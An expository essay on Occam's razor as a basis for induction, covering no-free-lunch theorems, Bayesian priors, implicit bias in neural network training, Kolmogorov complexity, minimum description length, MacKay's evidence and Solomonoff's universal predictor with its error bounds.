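# Occam's razor as a basis for models of reasoning agents and for explaining generalisation in deep learning

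## Why a learner needs a preference among hypotheses

Occam's razor is the principle that, when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, one should prefer the simpler. A hypothesis here is any rule that assigns probabilities to observations or labels to inputs, such as a law of planetary motion or a program that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The principle is vague as it stands, but in 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed making it exact by writing hypotheses as computer programs and giving shorter programs more weight.

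This raises the question of how to model a reasoner that prefers simple hypotheses, and what one can prove about it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest that optimal intelligence may consist only of optimal inference from experience and optimal decision making. If so, an exact version of Occam's razor would supply about half of a theory of intelligent agents. A second question is whether the same preference explains the success of deep learning, where very large neural networks do well on new examples even though they could simply memorise their training examples. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, expect the mathematics of program length to play a fundamental role in the explanation. But Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's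 Razor*, object that many recent accounts rely on the word "simplicity" where earlier ones relied on a theorem.

The razor is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century philosopher who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". The idea is older than Ockham. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it through medieval readers of Aristotle, and Newton later included a version in his rules of reasoning. Modern versions draw little from Ockham himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates the claim that it is rational to believe the simpler theory from the advice that it is rational to adopt the simpler theory as a working theory. The claim requires a reason to think that simple theories are true more often, while the advice can be justified by simple theories being easier to use, whether or not they are true.

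### Nineteen numbers and three observations

A learner needs a preference among hypotheses because evidence alone does not decide between them. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland illustrate this with a small example. An unknown function f takes each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number from 0 to 18. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

Most people will guess 0, but the observations alone do not favour any value of f(0). A function of this kind is a table with 19 rows, each holding one of 19 values, so there are 19^19 possible functions. The observations fill three rows and leave sixteen free, which cuts the number of possible functions by a factor of 6,859 to 19^16, or about 288 quintillion. All of these fit the data perfectly. In 19^15 of them (about 15 quintillion), f(0) is 0, and the count is the same for each of the other 18 values.

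The same is true for numbers other than 19. If there are n possible inputs and k possible values, and m of the inputs have been observed, then k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. At any unobserved input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions take each value.

The obvious candidate is f₁(x) = x. Here is another that fits, where one divides the result by 19 and keeps the remainder:

$$f_2(x) = (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) + x \pmod{19}$$

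The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ agrees with f₁ at all three observations. Multiplying out and reducing the coefficients in the same way gives the cubic f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, so f₂(0) = 9.

f₂ may seem rigged, and statistics seems to offer a reason to reject it. The advice is to choose a small class of functions so that a good fit is informative. There are only 19² = 361 straight lines (functions of the form a₁x + a₀, again keeping remainders). Two observations determine a line, so the third was a real test, which random values would pass only one time in 19. There are 19⁴ = 130,321 cubics, and for any value of f(0), some cubic passes through it and all three observations, so fitting the observations does not test a cubic.

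The argument so far favours f₁, but f₂ also belongs to a small class. There are 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, the same number as before, two observations determine one of them, and f₂ has passed the third observation at the same odds. Ebtekar and colleagues grant that choosing this class feels like cheating, since they took its leading terms from a function they had built to match the data. But counting functions could not distinguish a learner who already had this class before seeing the data from one who started with the lines. If f₁ is the truth, the lines do well and these cubics do badly, and the reverse holds if f₂ is the truth. A small class protects against overfitting, which is doing well on the observed data and much worse on new data, but not against underfitting, where nothing in the class comes close to the truth. Preferring low degree is not a safe general rule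 either. The function that is 0 up to 9 and 10 from there on is very easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it terribly.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. The bias may restrict the hypotheses the learner considers, for example to straight lines, or it may rank them without ruling any out.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems establish

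The counting argument is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which date from the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with an example in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier mornings. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors on one history, one error on three, two errors on three, and three errors on one. If the histories are equally likely, every rule therefore has an expected error rate of one half, including "always say tasty" and "expect the opposite of whatever happened yesterday".

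The general statement concerns error on inputs outside the training data, since any learner can look up the answers it has already seen. Write Φ for that error, d for the data, and A and B for any two learning algorithms. If all target functions are equally likely then, for the usual way of counting errors,

$$\mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, A) = \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, B)$$

Cross-validation, the standard way to choose between algorithms, holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the one with the smallest error on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the largest error. Wolpert, who proved the original No Free Lunch theorems, points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the two procedures perform equally well on average over all possible target functions.

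This result is easy to overinterpret, because the average gives every function the same weight and nearly all of the 19^19 tables have no pattern. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, argue that uniform weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the examples seen so far give no information about the next label. It is unsurprising that all algorithms do equally badly under that assumption. Wolpert denies that the theorems are an argument for a uniform distribution, and calls it a tool for proving things about other distributions. But he insists that the observation that the real world is not uniform does not settle which algorithm to use. In the 1990s he went further and put the burden of proof on anyone who prefers one algorithm to another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden lies with whoever posits a distribution over all possible learning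 problems, and their position seems stronger.

They keep a weaker statement that needs no distribution. Any algorithm that takes only data as its input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. So no such algorithm is universal, and each has an inductive bias that suits only some situations. As *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) points out, the theorem rules out guaranteed success on every problem, but many important problems may still have structure that a learner can find.

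Defending a bet on structure by its past success is circular, because it assumes that what worked before will work again. David Hume identified this circle in the eighteenth century. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge it, though they think it absurd to treat a patternless world as just as likely as an orderly one; nobody who has seen only black ravens gives equal odds to the next one being white. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the counting argument to learners that take their bias from past problems. In any case, the weaker statement is enough to conclude that a learner must start with a bias.

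### Priors, likelihoods and posteriors

Bayesian statistics has a place for the bias, and makes the learner write it down. Before seeing any data, the learner gives each hypothesis h a weight P(h), its prior, and the weights sum to one. The likelihood P(D | h) is the probability that h assigns to the data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the weight of h once the data are in:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

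The denominator adds up the same product over all hypotheses, so the posterior weights again sum to one. The learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior weight.

In the 19-number example, every hypothesis is a fixed table, so the likelihood is 1 if the table matches the observations and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule therefore gives mismatched tables probability 0 and scales up the rest in proportion. Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior over all 19^19 tables, hoping to avoid bias. After three observations, the posterior is uniform over the 19^16 remaining tables, and the probability that f(0) = 0 is 19^15/19^16 = 1/19, the same as before any observations. More data would not help, since even after eighteen observations each value at the last input would still have probability 1/19.

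Testing guesses on held-back data does not help an unbiased learner generalise either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a statistician who draws a random function from those that fit the data, checks it against held-back observations, and draws again whenever it fails. Eventually a function passes, but its values on the remaining inputs are still uniformly random.

Even a small prior preference for one hypothesis can determine what the learner predicts. Suppose the learner puts 1 per cent of its prior on f₁(x) = x and spreads the other 99 per cent evenly over all the tables. The three observations leave the 1 per cent untouched and cut the 99 per cent by a factor of 6,859. After rescaling, f₁ holds about 98.6 per cent of the posterior, and the learner is nearly sure that f(0) = 0. A learner who had put the same 1 per cent on f₂ would be just as sure that f(0) = 9. Both have applied Bayes' rule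 correctly to the same data. Since f₁ and f₂ each have likelihood 1, the ratio between their weights stays the same until an observation on which they differ.

A simplicity preference is then a prior that gives more weight to simple hypotheses. The statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed one for equations in 1921. The philosopher Karl Popper later objected that simpler theories are often less probable. His objection applies when the simpler theory is a special case of the other. Every circle is an ellipse, so "the orbit is a circle" cannot be more probable than "the orbit is an ellipse". The objection does not apply to hypotheses that exclude one another, such as f₁ and f₂, which cannot both be the true function. The laws of probability permit any split of weight between them.

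Such a prior does not escape the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert points out that a prior in favour of short programs creates real differences between algorithms because it is an assumption about which problems will turn up.

### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer typically takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear operation to them, and passes on the results. The adjustable numbers in those sums are called weights or parameters, and the layout of the layers is called the architecture. The architecture fixes a class of hypotheses, and each setting of the weights picks out one of them. A standard exercise is to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten categories. The network receives an image's pixel values and has to return the name of a category, such as "frog"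 or "truck".

Training starts from some initial weights, usually random ones, and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step the computer takes a small batch of examples, works out in which direction a slight change of the weights would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights a little that way. In symbols,

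$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_B(\theta_t)$$

where θ stands for all the weights together, η for the step size (the learning rate) and 𝓛_B for the loss on the batch B. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training often runs for many.

The training error is the share of training examples that the finished network gets wrong. The test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training, and it estimates the error on new data from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference between the training error and the error on new data. A network interpolates its training data if it gets every training example right.

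Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning that they have far more weights than training examples. Many different settings of the weights then fit the training data exactly but disagree about new inputs, which is the problem of the 19 numbers on a much larger scale. Such networks can memorise even randomly assigned labels, yet they tend to reach a low test error on natural data. Something other than the training data must therefore be guiding the choice among the networks that fit.

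A much simpler example shows where a learner's preference can come from. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) fits a smooth curve to n noisy samples using a sum of p Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial for each degree. There is a single best fit when p is smaller than n, but when p is larger, infinitely many combinations pass through every sample. Gradient descent that starts with all coefficients at zero ends at the combination whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. In the usual scaling, high-degree polynomials are smaller on average over the interval, so they need larger coefficients to contribute as much to the curve. The fit therefore uses low degrees as much as it can and high degrees sparingly, mostly to match the leftover noise. Rescaling the polynomials makes no difference when p is smaller than n,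 but when p is larger it changes the preference, even though the data and the set of available curves stay the same.

The preference for low degrees came from the scaling of the polynomials together with the training method, without anyone specifying it. Lavie and colleagues note that in Bayesian terms an inductive bias of this kind amounts to a choice of prior over functions. In a deep network, the corresponding prior is mostly implicit in the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser.

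## Measuring simplicity by description length

A prior that favours simple hypotheses needs a measure of simplicity. Most of the theory uses description length, the number of bits it takes to state something in a given code. This is a natural choice because a code and a prior are almost the same thing.

### Codes and probabilities

A binary code assigns each object a string of 0s and 1s, called its code word. The code is prefix-free if no code word is the beginning of another. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives an example in which a is 0, b is 10 and c is 11. Anyone can decode a sequence of these code words from left to right without commas, because none of them could continue into a longer one. If c were 01 instead, 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

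Short code words are scarce, because using one rules out every longer word that begins with it. Kraft's inequality makes this exact. If L(x) is the length of the code word for x, then every prefix-free code satisfies

$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1$$

and any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some prefix-free code. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, proves both halves by cutting up the interval from 0 to 1. The word 0 stands for all the binary fractions that start 0.0…, which fill the interval from 0 to ½. The word 10 takes the interval from ½ to ¾, and 11 takes the rest. A word of L bits always takes up a length of 2^−L. Since no word begins another, the intervals do not overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. For the converse, start with the lengths, sort them from shortest to longest, and lay intervals of size 2^−L side by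 side from the left. Each one lands exactly on the interval of some code word.

The numbers 2^−L therefore behave like the weights of a prior, and each extra bit in a code word halves its weight. If the weights sum to less than one, there is room for more code words. Conversely, any probability distribution P over a list of objects gives a code. Let L(x) be −log₂ P(x), rounded up to a whole number. Then 2^−L(x) is at most P(x), so Kraft's inequality holds and a code with these lengths exists.

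In the example of the 19 numbers, one learner put 1 per cent of the prior on f₁(x) = x and spread the rest over all 19^19 tables. In the matching code, f₁ takes 7 bits and every other table takes 81. Another learner put the 1 per cent on the cubic f₂, so in its code f₂ takes 7 bits. Both learners prefer short descriptions, but in different codes. Every prior over a list of hypotheses is a preference for short descriptions in some code, so the advice to prefer the shorter description doesn't favour any hypothesis until a code is chosen.

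This correspondence is the formal basis for treating a complexity measure as a prior in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026). It also underlies the training objectives that *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proposes for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. If the data come from P, code lengths of −log₂ P(x) are the shortest possible on average. But as Grünwald stresses, one can use a code without believing the matching distribution.

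### Kolmogorov complexity

In the 1960s Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a code that is not tied to any subject matter: computer programs. Fix a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program once it has a translation into its own language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

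$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

The programs have to mark their own end, so that they form a prefix-free code.

Grünwald compares two strings of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a single line of code with a loop can print. The other comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it will almost certainly be little more than a "print" command followed by the whole string.

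The "almost certainly" comes from a counting argument. There are 2^n strings of n bits. The number of programs with fewer than n − k bits is at most

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{\,n-k-1} = 2^{\,n-k} - 1$$

and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. With k = 20, that is less than one in a million. The argument does not depend on the machine and works for any code, provided that the code is fixed before the data arrive. Afterwards anyone can design a code in which the word for the observed string is simply 1.

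No program can compute K. If one could, we could add a few lines that go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity is over a billion bits. The whole program would contain only the K-calculator, those few lines and the number one billion, so it should be far shorter than a billion bits. If the calculator is enormous, we can use a larger number, which takes only a few more digits to write. But then a program of less than a billion bits prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. Gács compares the proof to Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the least number that cannot be defined in less than 100 words" seems to define that very number.

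We can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length eventually falls to K(x), but there is no general way to know when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print x. By the same reasoning, for any fixed set of axioms that proves only truths, there is a bound such that nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds it. Nearly all long strings are incompressible, but past that bound the axioms cannot be used to prove that any particular string is.

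### Changing the machine

K depends on the choice of U, and the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any universal machine U and any other machine V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

Since U is universal, it can run V's programs after reading a translator t, so that U(tp) = V(p) for every program p. Putting t in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program for x on U, with length K_V(x) plus the length of t. This proves the result, with c equal to the length of t, which does not depend on x.

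If V is also universal, the same argument works with the machines swapped, so a string's complexities on the two machines never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. If the translators are a million bits long, switching machines changes the complexity of an incompressible billion-bit string by at most about 0.1 per cent. With the same translators, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a 100-bit string. How much this matters is disputed.

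### Compressors and two-part codes

In practice, people replace K with the length of a more restricted kind of description that a computer can find. Every file compressor gives an upper bound on K, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that outputs the original.

The best-known family of such methods goes back to Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv in the 1970s. In one version, the compressor reads a string from left to right and makes a cut as soon as it has a phrase that has not occurred before. The string 0001000100010001 becomes

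0 | 00 | 1 | 000 | 10 | 001 | 0001

Each phrase consists of an earlier phrase (or nothing) and one new bit, so the compressor stores only the new bit and a pointer to the earlier phrase. The number of phrases is a measure of Lempel–Ziv complexity, though other versions divide the string into phrases a little differently.

The saving is small for short strings but grows with length. The 10,000-bit repetition of 0001 breaks into fewer than 300 phrases, which take less than 3,000 bits to store. A string of 10,000 coin tosses typically breaks into more than a thousand phrases, and its compressed version is longer than the original. Even on the repetitive string, Lempel–Ziv does much worse than the one-line program. It also detects only repetition, so as far as anyone can tell, it cannot compress the binary digits of π at all, although a short program can print as many of them as one likes.

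The minimum description length principle, or MDL, takes a different approach. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, partly inspired by Kolmogorov, and Chris Wallace had developed a close relative ten years earlier. In its simplest form it uses a two-part code. One first describes a hypothesis H, then describes the data D with the help of H, and picks the hypothesis with the smallest total

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

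Because code lengths correspond to probabilities, describing the data D using a hypothesis H takes −log₂ P(D | H) bits, so a hypothesis that fits better gives a shorter description of the data. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule shows that the hypothesis with the shortest total description, L(H) − log₂ P(D | H), also has the highest posterior weight under the prior 2^−L(H).

As an example, take a string of 100 bits that contains 20 ones, and suppose that the receiver already knows its length. If H is a fair coin, there is nothing to specify, and the data take 100 bits. The alternative is a biased coin. Its bias must be stated, and the obvious candidate is the observed share of ones. The number of ones is somewhere from 0 to 100, so stating it takes log₂ 101, or about 7 bits. With a probability of 0.2 for each one, the data take

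$$-20 \log_2 0.2 - 80 \log_2 0.8 \approx 72 \text{ bits}$$

The total is 79 bits, and the biased coin wins. (A further bit to say which kind of coin is in use would add the same amount to both sides.) The same calculation for two other strings gives a different picture:

| Data | Fair coin, total bits | Biased coin, bits for the bias | Biased coin, bits for the data | Biased coin, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
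| 20 ones in 100 | 100 | 7 | 72 | 79 |
| 40 ones in 100 | 100 | 7 | 97 | 104 |
| 400 ones in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 971 | 981 |

Stating the bias of a 100-bit string with 40 ones takes more bits than it saves, but stating it shortens the total description when the string is ten times as long and has the same share of ones.

The two-part code also prevents overfitting. A hypothesis could let the probability of a one depend on the previous k bits, but it would then need a separate frequency for each of the 2^k possible histories. With four bits of memory and 100 observations, stating 16 frequencies in this way takes 107 bits, more than the string itself. A hypothesis with 99 bits of memory can predict the last bit with certainty, so a method that selected only for fit might choose it. MDL rules it out because stating its 2^99 frequencies would take far more bits than the string.

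Some critics object that it is naive to expect simple models to be true in a complicated world. Grünwald replies that MDL is a strategy for small samples and makes no such assumption. The table supports this reply. If the true probability of a one is 0.4, a learner with 100 observations will usually choose the fair coin, which is wrong but not a bad predictor, and will switch to the biased coin as more data come in.

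The weak point of the two-part principle is L(H). The code above is wasteful, since stating each frequency only to within about 1/√n takes roughly half as many bits. Worse, a hypothesis that is long in one code can be short in another, and the principle does not specify which code to use. Later versions of MDL avoid the problem in many cases by encoding the data with one code for a whole family of hypotheses, which removes the need to encode any particular hypothesis.

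### Parameter counts and entropy

It is tempting to count parameters instead of bits, but a single parameter can hold any amount of information. Consider the family of functions sin(αx), where α is the only parameter, and label a point by whether the function is positive or negative there. Place n points at x = 2, 4, 8, …, 2^n, and choose any labels for them. Write the labels as binary digits b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, with 0 for positive and 1 for negative, and set

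$$\alpha = \pi \times 0.b_1 b_2 \dots b_n 1 \quad \text{(in binary)}$$

Multiplying by 2^i shifts the binary point i places to the right, so αx at the i-th point is π times a number whose whole part ends in the digit bᵢ. The sine is positive if that whole part is even and negative if it is odd, so every label is correct. The family can therefore fit any number of suitably placed points. But the description length grows with the number of points, because α takes n + 1 binary digits to write down.

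*Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) uses a similar formula with one parameter to reproduce drawings, a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", and small colour images. For a thousand data points at 8 bits each, the parameter must be about 8,000 bits long, or 2,400 decimal digits. It stores the data without compressing them, and the formula predicts nothing about new points.

Two families of functions with the same number of parameters can also differ in flexibility. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two laws that relate the strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. Stevens' law, y = ax^b, and Fechner's law, y = a ln(x + b), each have two parameters. The researchers generated many samples of four noisy points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law still fitted better in 67 per cent of them. Counting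 parameters can also overstate complexity, since a network whose million weights all equal 0.5 has a very short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that choosing a set of parameters for a family of functions is already choosing an encoding, and that no encoding is privileged.

Shannon entropy is a closer relative. It is the average code length under the best code for a distribution P:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 P(x)$$

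Unlike entropy, which is a property of a source, Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is a property of a single string x. Ten thousand tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of 10,000 bits whatever comes up, but if they all come up heads, the resulting string has a tiny K. When a distribution P has a short description, the average of K over strings drawn from P is close to the entropy H(P). The average cannot be below H(P), because no prefix-free code has a shorter average length. It cannot be much larger, because a program can contain the description of P followed by the code word for x in the code that matches P.

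Gács gives an example, due to Leonid Levin, in which the difference matters. In 30 elections in a row, the ruling party wins just over 99 per cent of the vote, and in every second election the digit after the 99 is the matching digit of π. If these digits are random, this sequence is as probable as any other, so its probability alone gives no reason for suspicion. But 30 random digits normally take about 100 bits to describe, while these take about 50 bits plus the length of a fixed program for computing π. Over enough elections, the length of that program becomes negligible. By the counting argument, honest elections would hardly ever produce a sequence that compresses so well.

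### MacKay's automatic razor

Bayesian statistics contains another preference for simplicity, which appears even if the prior does not favour simple models. The physicist David MacKay made it well known in machine learning. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, described Occam's razor as "automatically embodied" in the comparison of models by their evidence. A model here is a family of hypotheses with adjustable parameters θ, and its evidence is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over the prior on those parameters:

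$$P(D \mid M) = \int P(D \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta$$

The probabilities that a model gives to all possible data sets add up to one. A flexible model can fit many different data sets, so it can give each one only a little probability. A rigid model concentrates its probability on a few data sets and does better than the flexible model if one of those occurs.

To see the effect with the 19 numbers, suppose the straight lines are one model and the cubics another, with all members of each equally likely. One of the 361 lines fits the three observations, and 19 of the 130,321 cubics do, which is one cubic in 6,859. The evidence for the lines is therefore 19 times as high, so a learner who began with equal weight on the two models now favours the lines 19 to 1.

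*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) works through a more realistic case, comparing two laws for the height of a falling object, one quadratic in time and the other with an added cubic term. The quadratic law predicts the first measurement better by a factor of 1.2, the second by 2.9, the third by about 18 and the fourth by about 2, for a combined factor of about 120. The third factor is the largest because the first two measurements nearly determine the quadratic law, while the cubic law still allows a wide range of heights.

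Evidence can also be converted into a code length, which brings the automatic razor close to MDL. For the string with 20 ones in 100, averaging over all possible biases with equal weight gives a code length of about 76 bits. The two-part code took 79 because it specifies one particular bias. MacKay measures the penalty for a flexible model by the ratio of the range of plausible parameter values after seeing the data to the range before. The logarithm of this ratio measures the information gained about the parameters.

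But the size of the penalty depends on the prior over the parameters. In Fowlie's example, the penalty nearly disappears if the prior keeps the cubic term close to zero. The evidence does not depend on the length of the model's own description. The small family of cubics built around f₂ matches the lines in size and fit, so its evidence is exactly the same. A learner who still prefers the lines must have given them a higher prior probability.

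## Solomonoff induction, a predictor that weighs every program

MacKay's automatic razor compares models by their evidence, but it leaves open how much prior weight each model should have. Solomonoff proposed treating every program as a hypothesis and weighting it by its length. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) set out four versions of this idea, with few rigorous results. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, gave it a sound mathematical form. The resulting predictor is uncomputable, but it can learn any pattern a computer can produce.

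### Predicting a sequence with a mixture

Suppose bits arrive one at a time, and before each one a predictor assigns a probability to 0 and to 1. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that many other problems fit this format. To classify an image, for example, one can encode the earlier images and their labels as one long sequence of bits, add the new image, and predict the bits that come next. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, traces the set-up to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a logic that measures how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Like Carnap, Solomonoff wanted to predict directly from past data, without first stating a scientific law.

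Log loss, a standard measure of a predictor's performance, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, a predictor that gave the actual bit a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. If ν(x) is the product of the probabilities that a predictor ν gives to the successive bits of a sequence x, the total log loss on x is −log₂ ν(x). This is also the length of x in the code that matches ν (before rounding up), so predicting a sequence well amounts to compressing it well.

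A mixture combines several predictors ν₁, ν₂, … into one. Each has a positive weight wᵢ, the weights sum to at most one, and

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x), \qquad \xi(1 \mid x) = \frac{\xi(x1)}{\xi(x)}$$

where x1 stands for x followed by a 1. This is ordinary Bayesian prediction, with the weights as the prior.

Here is a mixture small enough to work out by hand. The hypothesis "all ones" has the code word 0 and therefore weight 1/2. "Alternating, starting with 1" has the code word 10 and weight 1/4, and "fair coin" has 11 and weight 1/4. If the data turn out to be all ones, the mixture behaves as follows:

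| Ones seen so far | Chance of another one | Total log loss so far, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.944 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.992 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.99976 | 0.9993 |

The chance of a 1 drops after the first observation because the alternating hypothesis fits that observation and predicts a 0 next. The second observation, also a 1, rules out that hypothesis and leaves only the fair coin and "all ones". Each further 1 halves the fair coin's weight relative to "all ones". The total loss rises towards 1 bit, the code length of the true hypothesis, but never reaches it.

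Other data give a similar result. On 1010101010, the mixture's loss is slightly less than the length of the code word for "alternating", which is 2 bits. On 1101000110, which is possible only under the fair coin, the mixture loses 12 bits, while the fair coin alone loses 10.

### Dominance and the regret bound

The regret of one predictor against another is the extra log loss it suffers on the same data. In the example, the mixture's regret against a hypothesis never exceeded the length of that hypothesis's code word. This holds for every mixture, and the proof takes one line. Since ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, it is at least as large as any one of them:

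$$\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

This property is called dominance. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \nu_i(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

So the regret against any member is at most minus the logarithm of its weight, which is L bits if the weight is 2^−L. The bound holds for any sequence x, whatever its length or source, even if an adversary chose it to make the mixture predict badly.

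The bound is of little use if no hypothesis in the mixture predicts the data well. On ten zeros, the three-hypothesis mixture loses 12 bits. It doesn't include the hypothesis "all zeros", so however many more zeros arrive, it will give the next one a probability of 1/2. Solomonoff's remedy is to include every hypothesis that a program can express.

### Coin flips as programs

The three-hypothesis mixture can also be described as a machine that reads a stream of coin flips and writes output bits that it can never erase. If the first flip is 0, the machine prints ones forever. If the first two flips are 10, it prints the alternating sequence, and if they are 11, it copies all later flips to its output. Its output begins with ten ones if the first flip is 0, or if the flips are 11 followed by ten ones. The probability of this is 1/2 + 1/4096, the same as under the mixture.

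Now replace this machine with a universal machine U of the same kind. The universal distribution M(x) is the probability that U, fed with coin flips, produces output that begins with x:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

The asterisk means that U may print more after x. The sum covers only programs that need their last bit to produce x, so no sequence of coin flips is counted twice. Each program contributes the probability that the coin flips produce it.

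Short programs get more weight even though the coin is fair. Rathmanner and Hutter explain this by padding. Of all the strings of 20 flips, 32,768 begin with any given 5-bit program, while only 32 begin with any given 15-bit program. The flips after the program ends make no difference, so a short program has more ways to occur. They regard this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, since it derives a preference for short descriptions from indifference between strings. Others doubt that simplicity plays any role here.

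Ebtekar and colleagues show that M is itself a mixture by splitting the coin flips into two parts. The first flips spell the code word of some machine T, with probability 2^−L if the code word has L bits, and U then runs T on the remaining flips. M is therefore a weighted sum over all machines that turn coin flips into sequences, including random sources as well as fixed patterns. By dominance, M's regret against any of these machines is at most L bits on any data, where L is the length of that machine's code word. L depends on the choice of U, and many regard this dependence as the theory's main weakness.

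M can predict well even if the world does not run on a program. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a biased coin whose bias no program can compute. Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) to a one after s ones in n tosses, approaches the true bias, whatever it is. Because a short program can apply the rule, M loses at most a few more bits than the rule does.

### How quickly M learns

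If a program of L bits prints an infinite sequence, M's total log loss on that sequence is at most L bits, no matter how many bits it predicts. If someone always bets on the bit to which M assigns the higher probability, each wrong bet means that M assigned the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2. That adds at least 1 bit to the loss, so there can be at most L wrong bets. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a looser limit of about 1.4L.

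Random sources need a different measure, because even a predictor that knows the source will often be wrong. Let μ be a computable probability distribution that generates the data, and compare M's probabilities with the true ones. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total expected squared difference is finite. In the form that Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, gives,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\big(M'(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \lesssim \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

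Here x_{<t} is the data before step t, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the source μ. M′ is M with its next-bit probabilities rescaled to sum to one, since they may not do so in M.

The proof relies mainly on the regret bound. M′ is at least as large as M, so its expected regret against μ is also at most about K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural logarithms. This regret is a sum with one term per step. If the true probability of a one is p and M′ assigns it q, that step's term is at least 2(p − q)², so the squared differences sum to at most half the regret.

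For a source with a description of 1,000 bits, the total is about 347, so on average M′ is off by more than 0.1 on at most about 35,000 steps of an infinite sequence. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), if a predictor that knows μ makes E wrong guesses on average, Solomonoff's makes at most E plus a term of order √E.

The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Solomonoff imagines a system that has become good at answering questions about algebra and suddenly receives questions about linguistics, so its errors rise. The theorem allows this because a source that covers both subjects has a longer description, which raises the limit on total error.

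In other cases, the bound on total error greatly overstates the error still to come. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one image of about a million bits. The theorem allows for a total error in the hundreds of thousands, but after the first copy, a very short instruction to print the same image again describes the rest of the sequence. A sharper bound, which uses the complexity of the source given the data so far, correctly implies that very few errors remain.

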